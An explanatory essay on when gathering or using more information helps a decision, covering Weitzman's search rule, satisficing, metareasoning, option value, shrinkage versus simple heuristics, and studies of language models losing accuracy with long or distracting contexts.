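Following this rule can mean starting with an option that looks worse. Weitzman describes a company researching two technologies, only one of which it will use. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and will save 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The interest rate is 10% per period. If the company could develop only one, alpha would be worth 55.5 and omega 19.7.

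But omega's reservation price is about 58.0 and alpha's is about 55.8, so the company should develop omega first. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the company can save the cost of developing alpha. If it starts with alpha, half the time the result will be poor enough that it should develop omega anyway. An agent searching for the best option should therefore sometimes start with a long shot, because a big success would end the search.

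The rule is simple because Weitzman assumes that Pandora knows the odds and costs in advance, can return to earlier prizes, and learns nothing about one box from opening another. He warns that the rule doesn't generalise easily. If Pandora can open only some of the boxes, for example, she can't use it to choose which ones. When boxes are similar, opening one reveals something about the rest, and the best strategy can become very complicated.

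Pandora also has to open a box before she can take its prize, whereas an agent can install an update without testing it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that letting Pandora take a box unopened can change both the order in which she should open boxes and when she should stop. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) describes one of Doval's examples, in which Pandora should open box C first, and the prize inside determines whether she should open A or B next.

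In an example from Hay and colleagues, an agent can't decide which of two options to investigate first without considering a third, whose value it already knows. Option 1 is worth 1.5 or −1.5, and option 2 is worth 1.75 or 0.25, with equal probability in each case. Learning either value reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the third option is terrible, the agent should investigate option 1 first, because finding that option 2 is worth only 0.25 wouldn't by itself change its choice. If the third option is worth 1, the agent should investigate option 2 first, because the same finding would now make it switch to the third.

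### Settling for good enough

All these methods require probabilities that an agent may not have. The economist Herbert Simon doubted that people in complex situations make such calculations. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed what economists call satisficing, in which a decision-maker sets an aspiration level that divides satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones, and looks for an option that reaches it.

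Simon gives the example of a house seller who considers $15,000 acceptable. One objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory. Simon replies that offers may come one at a time, so the seller may have to accept or reject $16,000 before knowing whether anyone will offer more. He also notes that his procedure doesn't require an explicit estimate of what more information would cost.

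Satisficing can save an enormous amount of work. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game has about 10²⁴ legal variations. In each of two positions, he could examine fewer than 100 variations by looking only for moves that led to clearly winning positions.

The cost of information still matters when choosing the aspiration level. Suppose the seller receives one offer a week, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and each week of waiting costs $200. If she rejects an offer of z, the next one will be higher with probability (20,000 − z)/10,000, and the average gain when it is higher is (20,000 − z)/2. Another week is worth its cost when the product of these two numbers exceeds 200, which is true for any z below $18,000. If a week costs $800, she should accept anything above $16,000. A seller who accepts $15,000 is acting as if each week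 cost at least $1,250. With identical buyers and known odds, satisficing at the right level is therefore the best policy, and it is a special case of Weitzman's rule.

An aspiration level can be bad if it is chosen without considering costs. For example, an agent might install an update only once the probability of a fault is below 5%. This works well if a test costs 1, because a single pass lowers the probability to 2.4%. But the agent will also test when a test costs 4, even though it should then install the update immediately. If it has no second threshold for giving up, it might test a faulty update indefinitely.

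### The value of more thinking

Thinking also takes time, so an agent can decide whether to think further in much the same way as it decides whether to run another test. Good suggested in 1968 that a chess program could use this idea to control its search. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed it into a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that their "value of computation" is how much doing a calculation and then continuing as well as possible is expected to improve the decision, minus the cost of all the calculations involved. When no calculation has a positive value, the agent should act.

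Suppose an agent estimates that plan A is worth 5 and plan B is worth 4. A detailed simulation of B will raise the estimate for B to 8 with probability 1/3, or lower it to 2 with probability 2/3. The agent will switch to B only if the estimate rises, so the simulation is worth 1/3 × (8 − 5) = 1 before subtracting the resources it uses. If the simulation could raise the estimate to 4.9 at most, the agent would choose A anyway, and the simulation would be worth nothing on its own.

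Simulating a bad action is much safer than trying it. Hay and colleagues argue that this makes a popular family of search methods, based on the mathematics of slot machines, a poor fit for guiding simulations. These methods avoid options that currently look bad, because someone playing a slot machine loses real money on every bad pull. An agent that simulates a faulty installation loses only computing time, so it can explore actions that it would never try in reality. The methods also have no rule for when to stop searching and act.

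Working out the value of a calculation can take longer than the calculation itself. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, therefore evaluated each step of a search as if it were the last. They called this assumption untenable in general, but their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Looking one step ahead can therefore work well, though it sometimes stops the search too soon. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same theory to language models, which can also do more or less reasoning before they answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents stop at sensible times.

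An agent that may run out of time can use an anytime algorithm, which produces a usable answer quickly and improves it for as long as it runs. A chess program might look for the best move by searching one move ahead, then two, then three. When its time runs out, it plays the best move from the last search it finished. An algorithm that gives no answer until it has considered everything leaves the agent with nothing to use if it is interrupted before it finishes.

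### Deciding how long to decide

Calculating how long to think takes time, so the agent might also have to calculate how long to spend on that calculation, and so on without end. Even the first calculation can take too long. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that choosing the best sequence of calculations is often harder than the original decision.

They reply that we should judge the agent's program instead of its individual decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better on average in the situations the machine will face. The agent doesn't have to prove that each decision took the right amount of time, because a designer can compare the possible programs in advance and the agent then runs the chosen one.

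An older ideal in AI research requires a program to eventually reach the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. Russell and Subramanian observe that a chess program could meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.

For the update, installing at once gives 4 units of utility, running one test gives 6.1, and the three-test plan gives 6.4. A designer who compares these once can program the agent to follow the three-test plan, which takes almost no thought to carry out. Each update then gives 2.4 units more than installing at once. Even if the comparison uses up 100 units, the designer recovers them after 42 updates, though using that many for a single update would be wasteful.

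The reply ends the regress for the agent, but the designer still has to decide when to stop designing. She might miss a better program, or spend too long finding a slightly better one. A fixed policy can also become wrong when circumstances change. If 60% of updates were faulty, an update that passed the first test would still have a 25% chance of being faulty. An agent following the three-test plan would install it, even though installing is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is below 1/6. A good program therefore needs a quick way to detect such changes, such as counting how many recent updates failed.

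Some reasoning about how to reason, or metareasoning, is still worthwhile. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* notes that optimal metareasoning is intractable, but that doing a little can be better than doing none or trying to do it perfectly. Russell and Subramanian prove that designers can build bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, and illustrate their results with an automated mail sorter, but they don't show that any existing AI agent is bounded-optimal. For most agents outside that class, designers will probably have to find good policies by testing them.

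### When waiting keeps an option open

Delay can also have a benefit when an action is irreversible and the agent will know more later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this for decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. A government that preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but if it develops the land now, it can't undo the development later.

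Suppose the agent can't undo an installation, but will know for certain by morning, from other users' reports, whether the update is faulty. Keeping the option open is then worth 5, before subtracting any loss from the delay. Now suppose the agent can easily undo a bad installation, so that a fault lowers utility by 5 instead of 50. Installing tonight then has an expected utility of 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, compared with 9 for waiting. The same information is therefore worth only 0.5, a tenth of its value when the installation can't be undone.

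Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that option value is a value of information. It compares choosing after learning the facts with choosing on present expectations, as Good's theorem does, so it can't be negative. Economists have sometimes confused it with the overall benefit of waiting, which can be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected the economist A. Myrick Freeman on this point. If waiting overnight does 6 units of harm because attackers are exploiting a security hole, the option is still worth 5, but the agent should install tonight. Arrow and Fisher thought irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, which we should then weigh against its costs as usual, so an irreversible action can still be right.

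Waiting has option value only if the agent will learn something, so an agent that feels uncertain but has no reason to expect better information gains nothing by postponing an irreversible action. Delay can also have irreversible effects. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate policy, where acting now commits money that a government can't get back, but waiting allows warming that it can't reverse. The size of the option value also varies. According to the OECD, a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica found that option value mattered considerably less than valuing the forests' other benefits correctly.

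Sometimes an agent can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann mention offshore oil, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough oil to sell. This strengthens the case for doing some of the action early, but not necessarily all of it. Suppose the agent looks after 100 identical computers, each of which accounts for 1% of the gain or loss from the update. It could update one tonight and see whether the update fails before installing it on the rest. If the trial would reveal any fault, the first installation has an expected utility of 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04. Updating the other 99 only if the update is safe adds 0.9 × 9.9 = 8.91. The total is 8.95 before subtracting any loss from delay, compared with 4 for updating every computer at once.

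An agent can also make an action reversible instead of looking for more information about it. For example, it could move the "old reports" folder to a temporary archive for a month before deleting it. If the payroll program failed during that month because its tax tables were in the folder, someone could restore them.

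## Can leaving information out make predictions more accurate?

Leaving information out can make predictions more accurate when an agent has too little data to learn how to use it, even if the information is true, relevant and free. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about an ideal agent and most prediction methods fall well short of that ideal.

### How an extra variable can hurt

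Suppose an agent wants to predict how long software updates will take. It has records of past updates, including each download's size and how many people were logged in. A common method is linear regression, which multiplies each variable by a number called a coefficient and adds up the results. The agent chooses the coefficients that best fit its records.

With a different set of records, the agent would have chosen different coefficients and made different predictions. Imagine that it repeats the exercise with many sets of the same size. The bias of a prediction is the gap between its average over all these sets and the value the agent should predict. The variance is how much the prediction changes from one set to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict from these variables. The average squared error is the sum of three parts:

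error = bias² + variance + noise

Adding a variable with a real effect usually reduces bias, because the model no longer omits that effect. But the agent must also estimate another coefficient, which increases variance.

Suppose the number of people logged in has a true coefficient of 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume this variable has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others, and that the noise has variance 1. If the agent leaves the variable out, its predictions are off by 0.1 times the variable, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the average squared error. If the agent includes it, the error in estimating the coefficient adds about 1/n, where n is the number of past updates. The two errors are equal at about 100 updates, so the agent should leave the variable out if it has 50 updates (1/n = 0.02) and include it if it has 200 (1/n = 0.005).

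The variable is equally relevant in every case, but with 50 updates the agent's estimate of the variable's coefficient is so imprecise that it will have the wrong sign about a quarter of the time.

Including or leaving out one weak variable makes little difference when noise alone contributes 1 to the error. The choice matters more with ten such variables. With 50 updates, leaving out all ten adds 0.1 to the error, while including them adds more than 0.2. A model with many variables can closely fit chance patterns in its own records and then predict new cases badly, which statisticians call overfitting. An agent can check for this by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to some of its records and testing it on the rest.

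### Simple rules against regression

Some psychologists have argued that people do well with rules that ignore most of the evidence. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested a rule called Take The Best on questions about which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who recognises only one of the cities picks that one. If she recognises both, she goes through a list of yes-or-no facts, starting with the most reliable. As soon as one favours a city, she picks that city and ignores the remaining facts. One fact on the list is whether a city has a football team in the top league. When only one of the two cities has such a team, that city is the larger one 87% of the time.

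The contest used all 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, nine facts about each, and simulated people who knew varying amounts. Take The Best answered correctly 65.8% of the time on average, and regression 65.7%. Tallying, which counts the facts in each city's favour, scored 65.6%. Take The Best looked up an average of 5.9 of the 20 possible pieces of information per question.

Ignoring most of the facts didn't make the predictions less accurate, but this contest didn't test for overfitting. Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated the regression's coefficients from the true populations of all 83 cities, so the regression was never tested on a new case.

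More surprisingly, simulated people in the contest sometimes did worse after learning about more cities. If someone knows only which city names she recognises, and she recognises half of them, she will recognise exactly one city in about half of the questions. She gets 80% of those right, a figure taken from a survey of 26 students at the University of Chicago, and guesses the rest, so she scores 65% overall. If she recognises every city, she has to guess every time and scores 50%. Recognition is useful evidence of size because people hear more about large cities. Someone who memorises a complete list of names loses that evidence, unless she remembers which names she knew before. An AI agent could avoid the problem by recording how often it has come across each name.

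In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein organised a larger contest, which did test predictions about new cases. Its 20 subjects included school dropout rates and fish fertility, according to the course notes *Model complexity*. Take The Best was right 71% of the time, compared with 69% for a rule that weighted all the variables equally and 68% for regression.

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalysed one of these subjects, the prices of 22 houses. The task was to say which of two houses had sold for more, using ten variables such as living space and the number of fireplaces. Take The Best predicted better than regression when they trained both methods on 20 pairs of houses and tested them on the remaining pairs, but regression did better when they trained both on 100 pairs. We would expect this pattern if regression's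 problem was a shortage of data.

### Equal shares

Investors face the same problem when they decide how to divide their money. Finance theory has a formula for the best division, based on each asset's expected return, how much that return varies, and how closely the assets' returns move together. The investor has to estimate all of these from past prices. A much simpler rule is to divide the money equally among the assets.

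DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 more sophisticated models on seven datasets. No model consistently did better than equal division when tested on data from after the period used for estimation. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they calculated that the standard formula would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division for 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

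The formula does badly because small errors in estimated returns can lead to extreme investments. An earlier draft of the paper, *1/N* (2006), gives the example of two assets that both return 8% a year on average, are equally risky and move almost exactly together. The investor should put half of her money in each. But if she overestimates the first asset's return by one percentage point, the formula would have her put 635% of her money into it, raising the extra 535% by borrowing the second asset and selling it.

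*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the study with data up to 2023. It used the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's average return above the risk-free rate by the variability of its returns. For a set of US industries, the formula achieved a ratio of 0.55 on the data used to fit it, but only 0.06 when used to choose shares for the following month. Equal shares achieved 0.22. On another dataset, the formula achieved 0.42 and equal shares 0.19, although equal shares did better on a second measure that also penalises risk. On some datasets, more of the sophisticated models beat equal shares than in the original study, but none did so on every dataset and measure.

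Investing equal shares in every asset may also be a better rule than it looks. Yuan and Zhou (2024) prove in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* that the Sharpe ratio of an equal-share portfolio approaches the best possible one as the number of assets grows, provided that a single factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks average out. So an investor who ignores the data on individual assets and uses equal shares may still be relying on a roughly correct assumption about the market as a whole.

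### Less weight instead of none

So far the agent has either estimated a coefficient from the data or treated it as zero. It could also shrink the estimate towards zero by multiplying it by a number c between 0 and 1. For the variable with a true coefficient of 0.1, this adds (1 − c)² × 0.01 + c²/n to the error. The first term is the squared bias from shrinking, and the second is the remaining variance. The value of c that minimises this added error is 0.01/(0.01 + 1/n), which is 1/3 with 50 updates, 1/2 with 100 and 2/3 with 200.

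| Past updates | Leave out | Include in full | Shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

Shrinking is best in every row. With 50 updates, the agent does better leaving the variable out than including it in full, but it does better still by giving it a third of its estimated weight.

Shrinking has a Bayesian justification. Before looking at the data, an agent may believe that most coefficients are fairly close to zero. Bayesian updating combines this prior with the data. With few records, the result stays close to the prior, and with many, the data mostly determine it. A stronger prior takes more data to outweigh.

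Parpart and colleagues use this idea to explain why simple rules work. Suppose an agent is sure that every variable counts in a known direction, for instance that more living space never lowers a house's price, and believes that all the coefficients are near zero. As this prior gets stronger, the coefficients shrink and the data have less influence on their relative sizes, which alone determine which of two houses the model prefers. In the limit all the coefficients are equal, so the agent just counts the points in favour of each house. Tallying is therefore what a Bayesian agent would do if its prior were so strong that no data could change it.

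They derive Take The Best from a second model, whose prior concerns the overlap between variables. Large houses tend to have more bedrooms and higher taxes, so these variables partly repeat the same information. Regression adjusts for this overlap but needs data to estimate it. As the prior against such adjustments gets stronger, the weight on each variable depends more on how well that variable predicts on its own. In the limit, if the model also bases each decision only on the variable with the strongest signal, it gives the same answers as Take The Best.

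This puts each simple rule at one end of a range, with a form of regression at the other end and models that use all the data but give it less weight in between. Parpart and colleagues tested the whole range on the 20 subjects from the 1999 contest, using 10, 20 or 115 pairs for training and averaging over 1,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary regression often lost to the simple rules when it had only 10 or 20 pairs. Tallying beat it on 11 of the 20 subjects, and Take The Best on 18. But Parpart and colleagues report that models between the two ends did best on all 20. (Their appendix is slightly more cautious about the version based on Take The Best, for which it says the peak was "usually" in the middle.)

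They also found that regression beat tallying when they gave the models the direction of every variable in advance. Much of regression's trouble with small samples therefore seems to come from getting directions wrong, which a little background knowledge can prevent.

An agent that shrinks its estimates would probably do less well than the experiment suggests. Parpart and colleagues tried about 20 strengths of prior and plotted the accuracy of each on the test pairs, whereas an agent has to choose a strength before it sees the answers. They also took the directions of the variables from the full data, including the test pairs. But the best strength for a given subject was roughly the same whatever the amount of training data, so an agent could probably learn a reasonable strength from similar problems.

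Investment research supports a compromise, though less clearly. Yuan and Zhou find that mixing equal shares with estimated ones beats using equal shares alone when there are few assets relative to the amount of data, but not when there are many.

### Does this refute the principle of total evidence?

The principle of total evidence covers everything the agent knows, including what it knew before it looked at the records. An agent that has handled thousands of updates may know that most variables barely affect how long they take, but ordinary regression does not use this knowledge. So when a simple rule predicts better than regression, regression has used all the data but not all the agent's evidence. Parpart and colleagues conclude that "it is never optimal to discard information" if the agent combines it with the right prior.

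The condition about the prior is important. Suppose the agent has 50 past updates and wrongly believes that coefficients are typically around 1, when the true one is 0.1. Without data on the number of people logged in, it would use its average guess of zero, which would add 0.01 to its error. With the data, it trusts its estimate almost completely (c is 0.98), which adds 0.019. The free data make its predictions worse, although the agent expected them to reduce this part of its error from 1 to about 0.02. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which measures the value of information by the agent's own probabilities and doesn't guarantee that an agent with bad probabilities will do better in practice.

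A completeness requirement should therefore let an agent consider a variable and give it little or no weight. A rule that every relevant variable must influence the result would make some predictions worse. An agent that doesn't trust its prior can compare models by cross-validation, and if it has only a few records, a simple rule may be the best it can find. A simple rule can also save effort, since Take The Best stops looking at the first decisive fact, whereas the intermediate models need every variable. (An organisation may also have to exclude a variable for reasons other than accuracy, as with protected traits such as race.)

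### More confidence without more accuracy

People who receive more information often become more confident without becoming more accurate. In a 1973 study, the psychologist Paul Slovic asked eight experienced horse-race handicappers to predict the results of past races. Each first saw the five pieces of information he considered most useful, then 10, 20 and 40. With five pieces, their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Their confidence kept rising as they received more, but on average they were no more accurate with 40 pieces than with five.

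Eight people is a very small sample, but later studies had similar results. In 2008 Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie published three studies in which people made predictions, for example about American football games, as they received more information. Their confidence increased more than their accuracy. The researchers suggest that people don't allow for their limited ability to use the extra information.

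Overlapping information could produce the same effect. After one flag from the update test, the probability of a fault is 0.47. Suppose the agent runs the same test again and gets another flag. If the test always repeats its own mistakes, the second flag adds no information, but an agent that treats it as independent evidence will calculate a probability of 0.88.

The agent refuses the update either way, so counting the same evidence twice doesn't change its decision. This may partly explain why rules that ignore overlap can choose well. But the agent's confidence is now far too high, which matters if it uses that confidence to decide when to stop testing. At 0.47 it should still run a different test, because the update may well be safe, but at 0.88 it would reject the update without one.

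## Do language models answer worse when given more to read?

Language models often answer worse when they have more to read, especially if the extra text is about the right subject but doesn't contain the answer. Strong recent models lose much less accuracy from extra text than small ones do. They lose far more when someone cuts text that turns out to matter.

A language model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context, the text it reads when it produces an answer. An agent that has to consider everything will therefore tend to build long contexts, and each search adds more text. If extra text makes a model overlook or misuse information it already had, Good's theorem doesn't apply, and even free information can make its decisions worse.

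In the 2023 paper *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to arithmetic problems and found that models made more mistakes. In *Lost in the Middle*, published the same year, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used facts at the beginning or end of a long context more reliably than facts in the middle.

### How attention divides a fixed total

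A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict the next token, it gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights:

weight of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the tokens

The model then combines information from the tokens in proportion to these weights. This process is called attention, and the model repeats it in many separate units, its attention heads. Within each head the weights add up to 1, so any weight given to new text reduces the total weight on the text that was already there.

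For simplicity, suppose each passage has a single score. The passage with the answer scores 2, which gives it e² ≈ 7.4 units, and three unrelated passages score 0, which gives them one unit each. The right passage gets 7.4 out of 10.4 units, or 71% of the attention. Adding either seven more unrelated passages or one more passage that scores 2 lowers this to 42%, so a passage that resembles the right one can take as much attention from it as seven unrelated ones.

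### When the extra text is on topic

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, tested how much such passages matter. They took general-knowledge questions from four collections, put the passage containing the answer into a context of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and filled the rest with distractors, meaning material that doesn't help to answer the question. Hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a search program had found for the question, excluding any that contained the answer. The others were either random Wikipedia passages or a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky.

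They kept the length fixed and varied the share of hard distractors. The table shows accuracy on one collection, Natural Questions, at 128,000 tokens, with the repeated sentences filling the remaining space. The last column shows how much of the total loss came from the first 10% of hard distractors. It would be 10% if every hard distractor did equal damage.

| Model | No hard distractors | 10% hard | All hard | Loss from the first 10% |
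|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 58% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 50% |

(The text of the paper gives 58% for Qwen2.5-7B, but its detailed results match that figure to Llama-3.1-8B.)

The pattern is common but not universal. For the largest model, the first 10% caused only 32% of the loss on a second collection and 22% on a third. On Natural Questions at 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing from the first 10% and only 6.5 points when all the distractors were hard.

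Ten percent of a 128,000-token context is also a lot of text, roughly a hundred misleading passages of 100 to 150 tokens each. With about ten such passages (1%), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on Natural Questions, but by 10 points on HotpotQA, where a model has to combine several facts. An agent that reads two or three unhelpful search results probably loses little accuracy from this effect.

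Gao and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for the share of attention that goes to the right passage:

attention = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

The 1 in the denominator represents the right passage, and the other terms measure everything else relative to it. The share of distractors that are hard is p. If all the distractors were weak, they would attract a times as much attention as the right passage, and if they were all hard, b times as much. The question and instructions attract c times as much. In a long context, a and b are so large that the 1 and c hardly matter, and the formula becomes approximately

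attention = (1/a) × 1 / (1 + p(b/a − 1))

How fast the right passage loses attention now depends only on b/a, the ratio of the attention a hard distractor attracts to the attention a weak one attracts. If the hard distractor's score is 4 higher, b/a is e⁴, or about 54.6. When a tenth of the distractors are hard (p = 0.1), the denominator is 1 + 0.1 × 53.6 = 6.36, so the right passage gets 1/6.36, or about 16%, of the attention it had with only weak distractors.

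| Hard distractors | Attention left on the right passage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 3.6% |
| 100% | 1.8% |

Reading the table from the bottom up shows why cleaning up a bad context can help less than expected. Replacing nine tenths of the hard distractors with weak ones raises attention on the right passage from 1.8% to only 16% of its original level.

The formula describes attention, and accuracy falls much less than attention does. When Gao and colleagues measured the scores inside Llama-3.1-8B, the average difference between hard and weak distractors was 5.83, which makes b/a about 340. The first 10% of hard distractors should cut attention to the right passage by 97% according to the formula, but the model still answered 72.5% of the questions correctly. Evidently it can often find the answer with very little attention on that passage. The measurements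 also covered only the 1% to 2% of attention heads that do most to find relevant text.

They then tried removing distractors from contexts of about 131,000 tokens, using the two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. One series started with 80% hard distractors and removed only those. Another started with 20% hard distractors and removed only the random passages. As the contexts shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved by almost the same amount in both series, so the filtering helped mainly by making the context shorter. The results differed clearly only at 27,000 tokens, when the first series had almost no hard distractors left and the distractors in the second were almost all hard.

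They advise keeping misleading passages out from the start by favouring precision (most of what a search returns is useful) over recall (the search finds everything useful). A completeness requirement favours recall, so an agent that searches broadly to meet it will collect many of the passages that do the most harm.

Some text closely resembles the right passage but contradicts it. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to find a numeric code. Sentences about other codes, such as a "backup code", did not lower accuracy. But when one of 50 distractors was identical to the right sentence except for its number, accuracy fell by about a third. With two such distractors, it fell by about two thirds. If nothing else in the context identified the right sentence, even a perfect reader would have had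 to guess, and would have been right half the time with one such distractor and a third of the time with two. The test may therefore measure the effect of contradictory information more than the effect of distraction. An agent that finds two different codes should report the conflict.

### Is length itself harmful?

The repeated sentences in Gao and colleagues' experiment are nearly meaningless, so they allow a rough check on the effect of length alone. With no hard distractors, going from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered accuracy on Natural Questions only from 89% to 87% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 93% to 91.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B. But the added length clearly hurt Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy fell from 84.5% to 68%, and the smallest model, whose accuracy fell from 76% to 55.5%.

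Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, went further by using blank filler. They split short problems into the facts and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens between them. In the simplest task, the facts were the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three. To check whether a model could still find the facts, they separately asked it to repeat them word for word. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could repeat the facts for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24%.

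Replacing the essays with blank space reduced the damage but didn't remove it. Du and colleagues then blocked two small models from attending to the filler, so that it could affect only the distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy on the sums still fell from 97% to 47%. The fixed total of attention can't explain this drop, because none of it could go to the filler. Du and colleagues connect the loss to earlier work suggesting that training leaves models biased towards some positions in a text.

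The larger commercial models in the study were much steadier. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum right at every length, and Gemini solved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the school arithmetic problems when blank space was added. A Claude model, however, appears to have lost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions. That would leave it well below the 25% it could get by guessing, which suggests it had trouble answering in the expected format. The published table also contains identical rows for this model on two unrelated tasks, so at least one of the rows is probably wrong.

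A study of newer models found that length alone explained little of the drop in accuracy. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 simple items at once and asked for a total, such as the number of positive film reviews. They used only items that every model got right individually. The models did well on most tasks with fewer than 50 items, but accuracy dropped noticeably above 200, and at 2,000 every model gave the right total less than 20% of the time.

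To separate the effect of the number of items from that of input length, the researchers added meaningless sentences that more than doubled the average length of an item. The success rate for a given number of items hardly changed. Across all the tests in this part of the study, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with length. Among inputs with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero.

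Accuracy collapses partly because the task demands an exact total. A model that judges each review correctly 99.9% of the time will get all 1,000 right only 37% of the time. Someone who wants to know roughly what share of reviews are positive may still get a useful answer. The length tests also left out the most expensive models and extremely long inputs, so they don't rule out an effect of length in those cases.

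These results are compatible with Du and colleagues' if length alone mostly hurts small or older models, while having to process many items hurts all models. The number of items may be the more serious problem for a completeness requirement, because models seldom report skipping any. Chen and colleagues also asked models to list a result for every item. In 171 runs the model left some out, and it suggested splitting the work into batches in only 27 of those runs.

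### What one irrelevant sentence does inside a model

Even a short irrelevant sentence can make the right answer less likely. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The capital of Germany is", which a model should complete with "Berlin". Putting "Computers are useful" in front of this phrase lowers the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1. The odds of "Berlin" over any word whose score stays the same fall to about a third of what they were.

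To find the cause, they changed parts of the model's internal activity and observed the effect on its answer. The information about Germany remained intact at the position of the word "Germany". But some attention heads copied words from the irrelevant sentence to the end of the text, where the model makes its prediction. A small group, which they call intrusion heads, moved part of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. These heads then added information related to computers and contributed less support for "Berlin".

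Support for "Berlin" fell mostly because the question contributed less to it, and hardly at all because the irrelevant sentence directly lowered it. This would be expected if each attention head has a fixed total of attention to divide.

Kukreja and colleagues also blocked about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added text when the model makes its prediction. Across four tasks, this restored an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to the distractors, while mostly preserving the benefit of helpful text. Blocking about 20 heads restored only 31%, because the larger group included heads that also pick up useful information.

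These results come from five small or older open models. Four have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the fifth, GPT-2 XL, dates from 2019. The irrelevant texts used to trace the mechanism had only about 12 or 100 tokens, so the explanation covers the effect of irrelevance, not of length. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, and someone has to mark which part of the prompt is added context. Nobody has shown that the largest current models contain similar heads.

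### How much of the effect remains in stronger models

In tests so far, unrelated text seems to do little harm to strong models from 2026. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) tested four models on BABILong, which takes simple facts about where people and objects are and hides them in the text of old books. He cut contexts of up to 32,000 tokens to a quarter of their length by removing book text while keeping every fact.

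Removing most of the irrelevant text helped the two weaker models: Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 20% to 28% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 33% to 43%. GPT-5.5 improved only from 93% to 95% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 72.5% to 73.3%, and neither gain was statistically significant. Opus still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, so the irrelevant text wasn't the main cause of its errors. However, a quarter of the questions had no book text to remove, so the averages somewhat understate the effect of removing it. On a second test, with contexts of up to 200,000 tokens, removing irrelevant material again made no significant difference to either model.

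Training can also reduce the effect. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on a new model, describes a test in which the model answers factual questions from memory, with and without documents that don't contain the answer. These documents lowered its scores by 30% to 40%, even though earlier training on long texts had improved its results on standard long-context tests. After the developers trained it on questions accompanied by irrelevant documents, the loss fell to 10%.

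*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several basic tasks, mostly with 128,000 tokens of context, but that all the models did far worse as the tasks became more complex.

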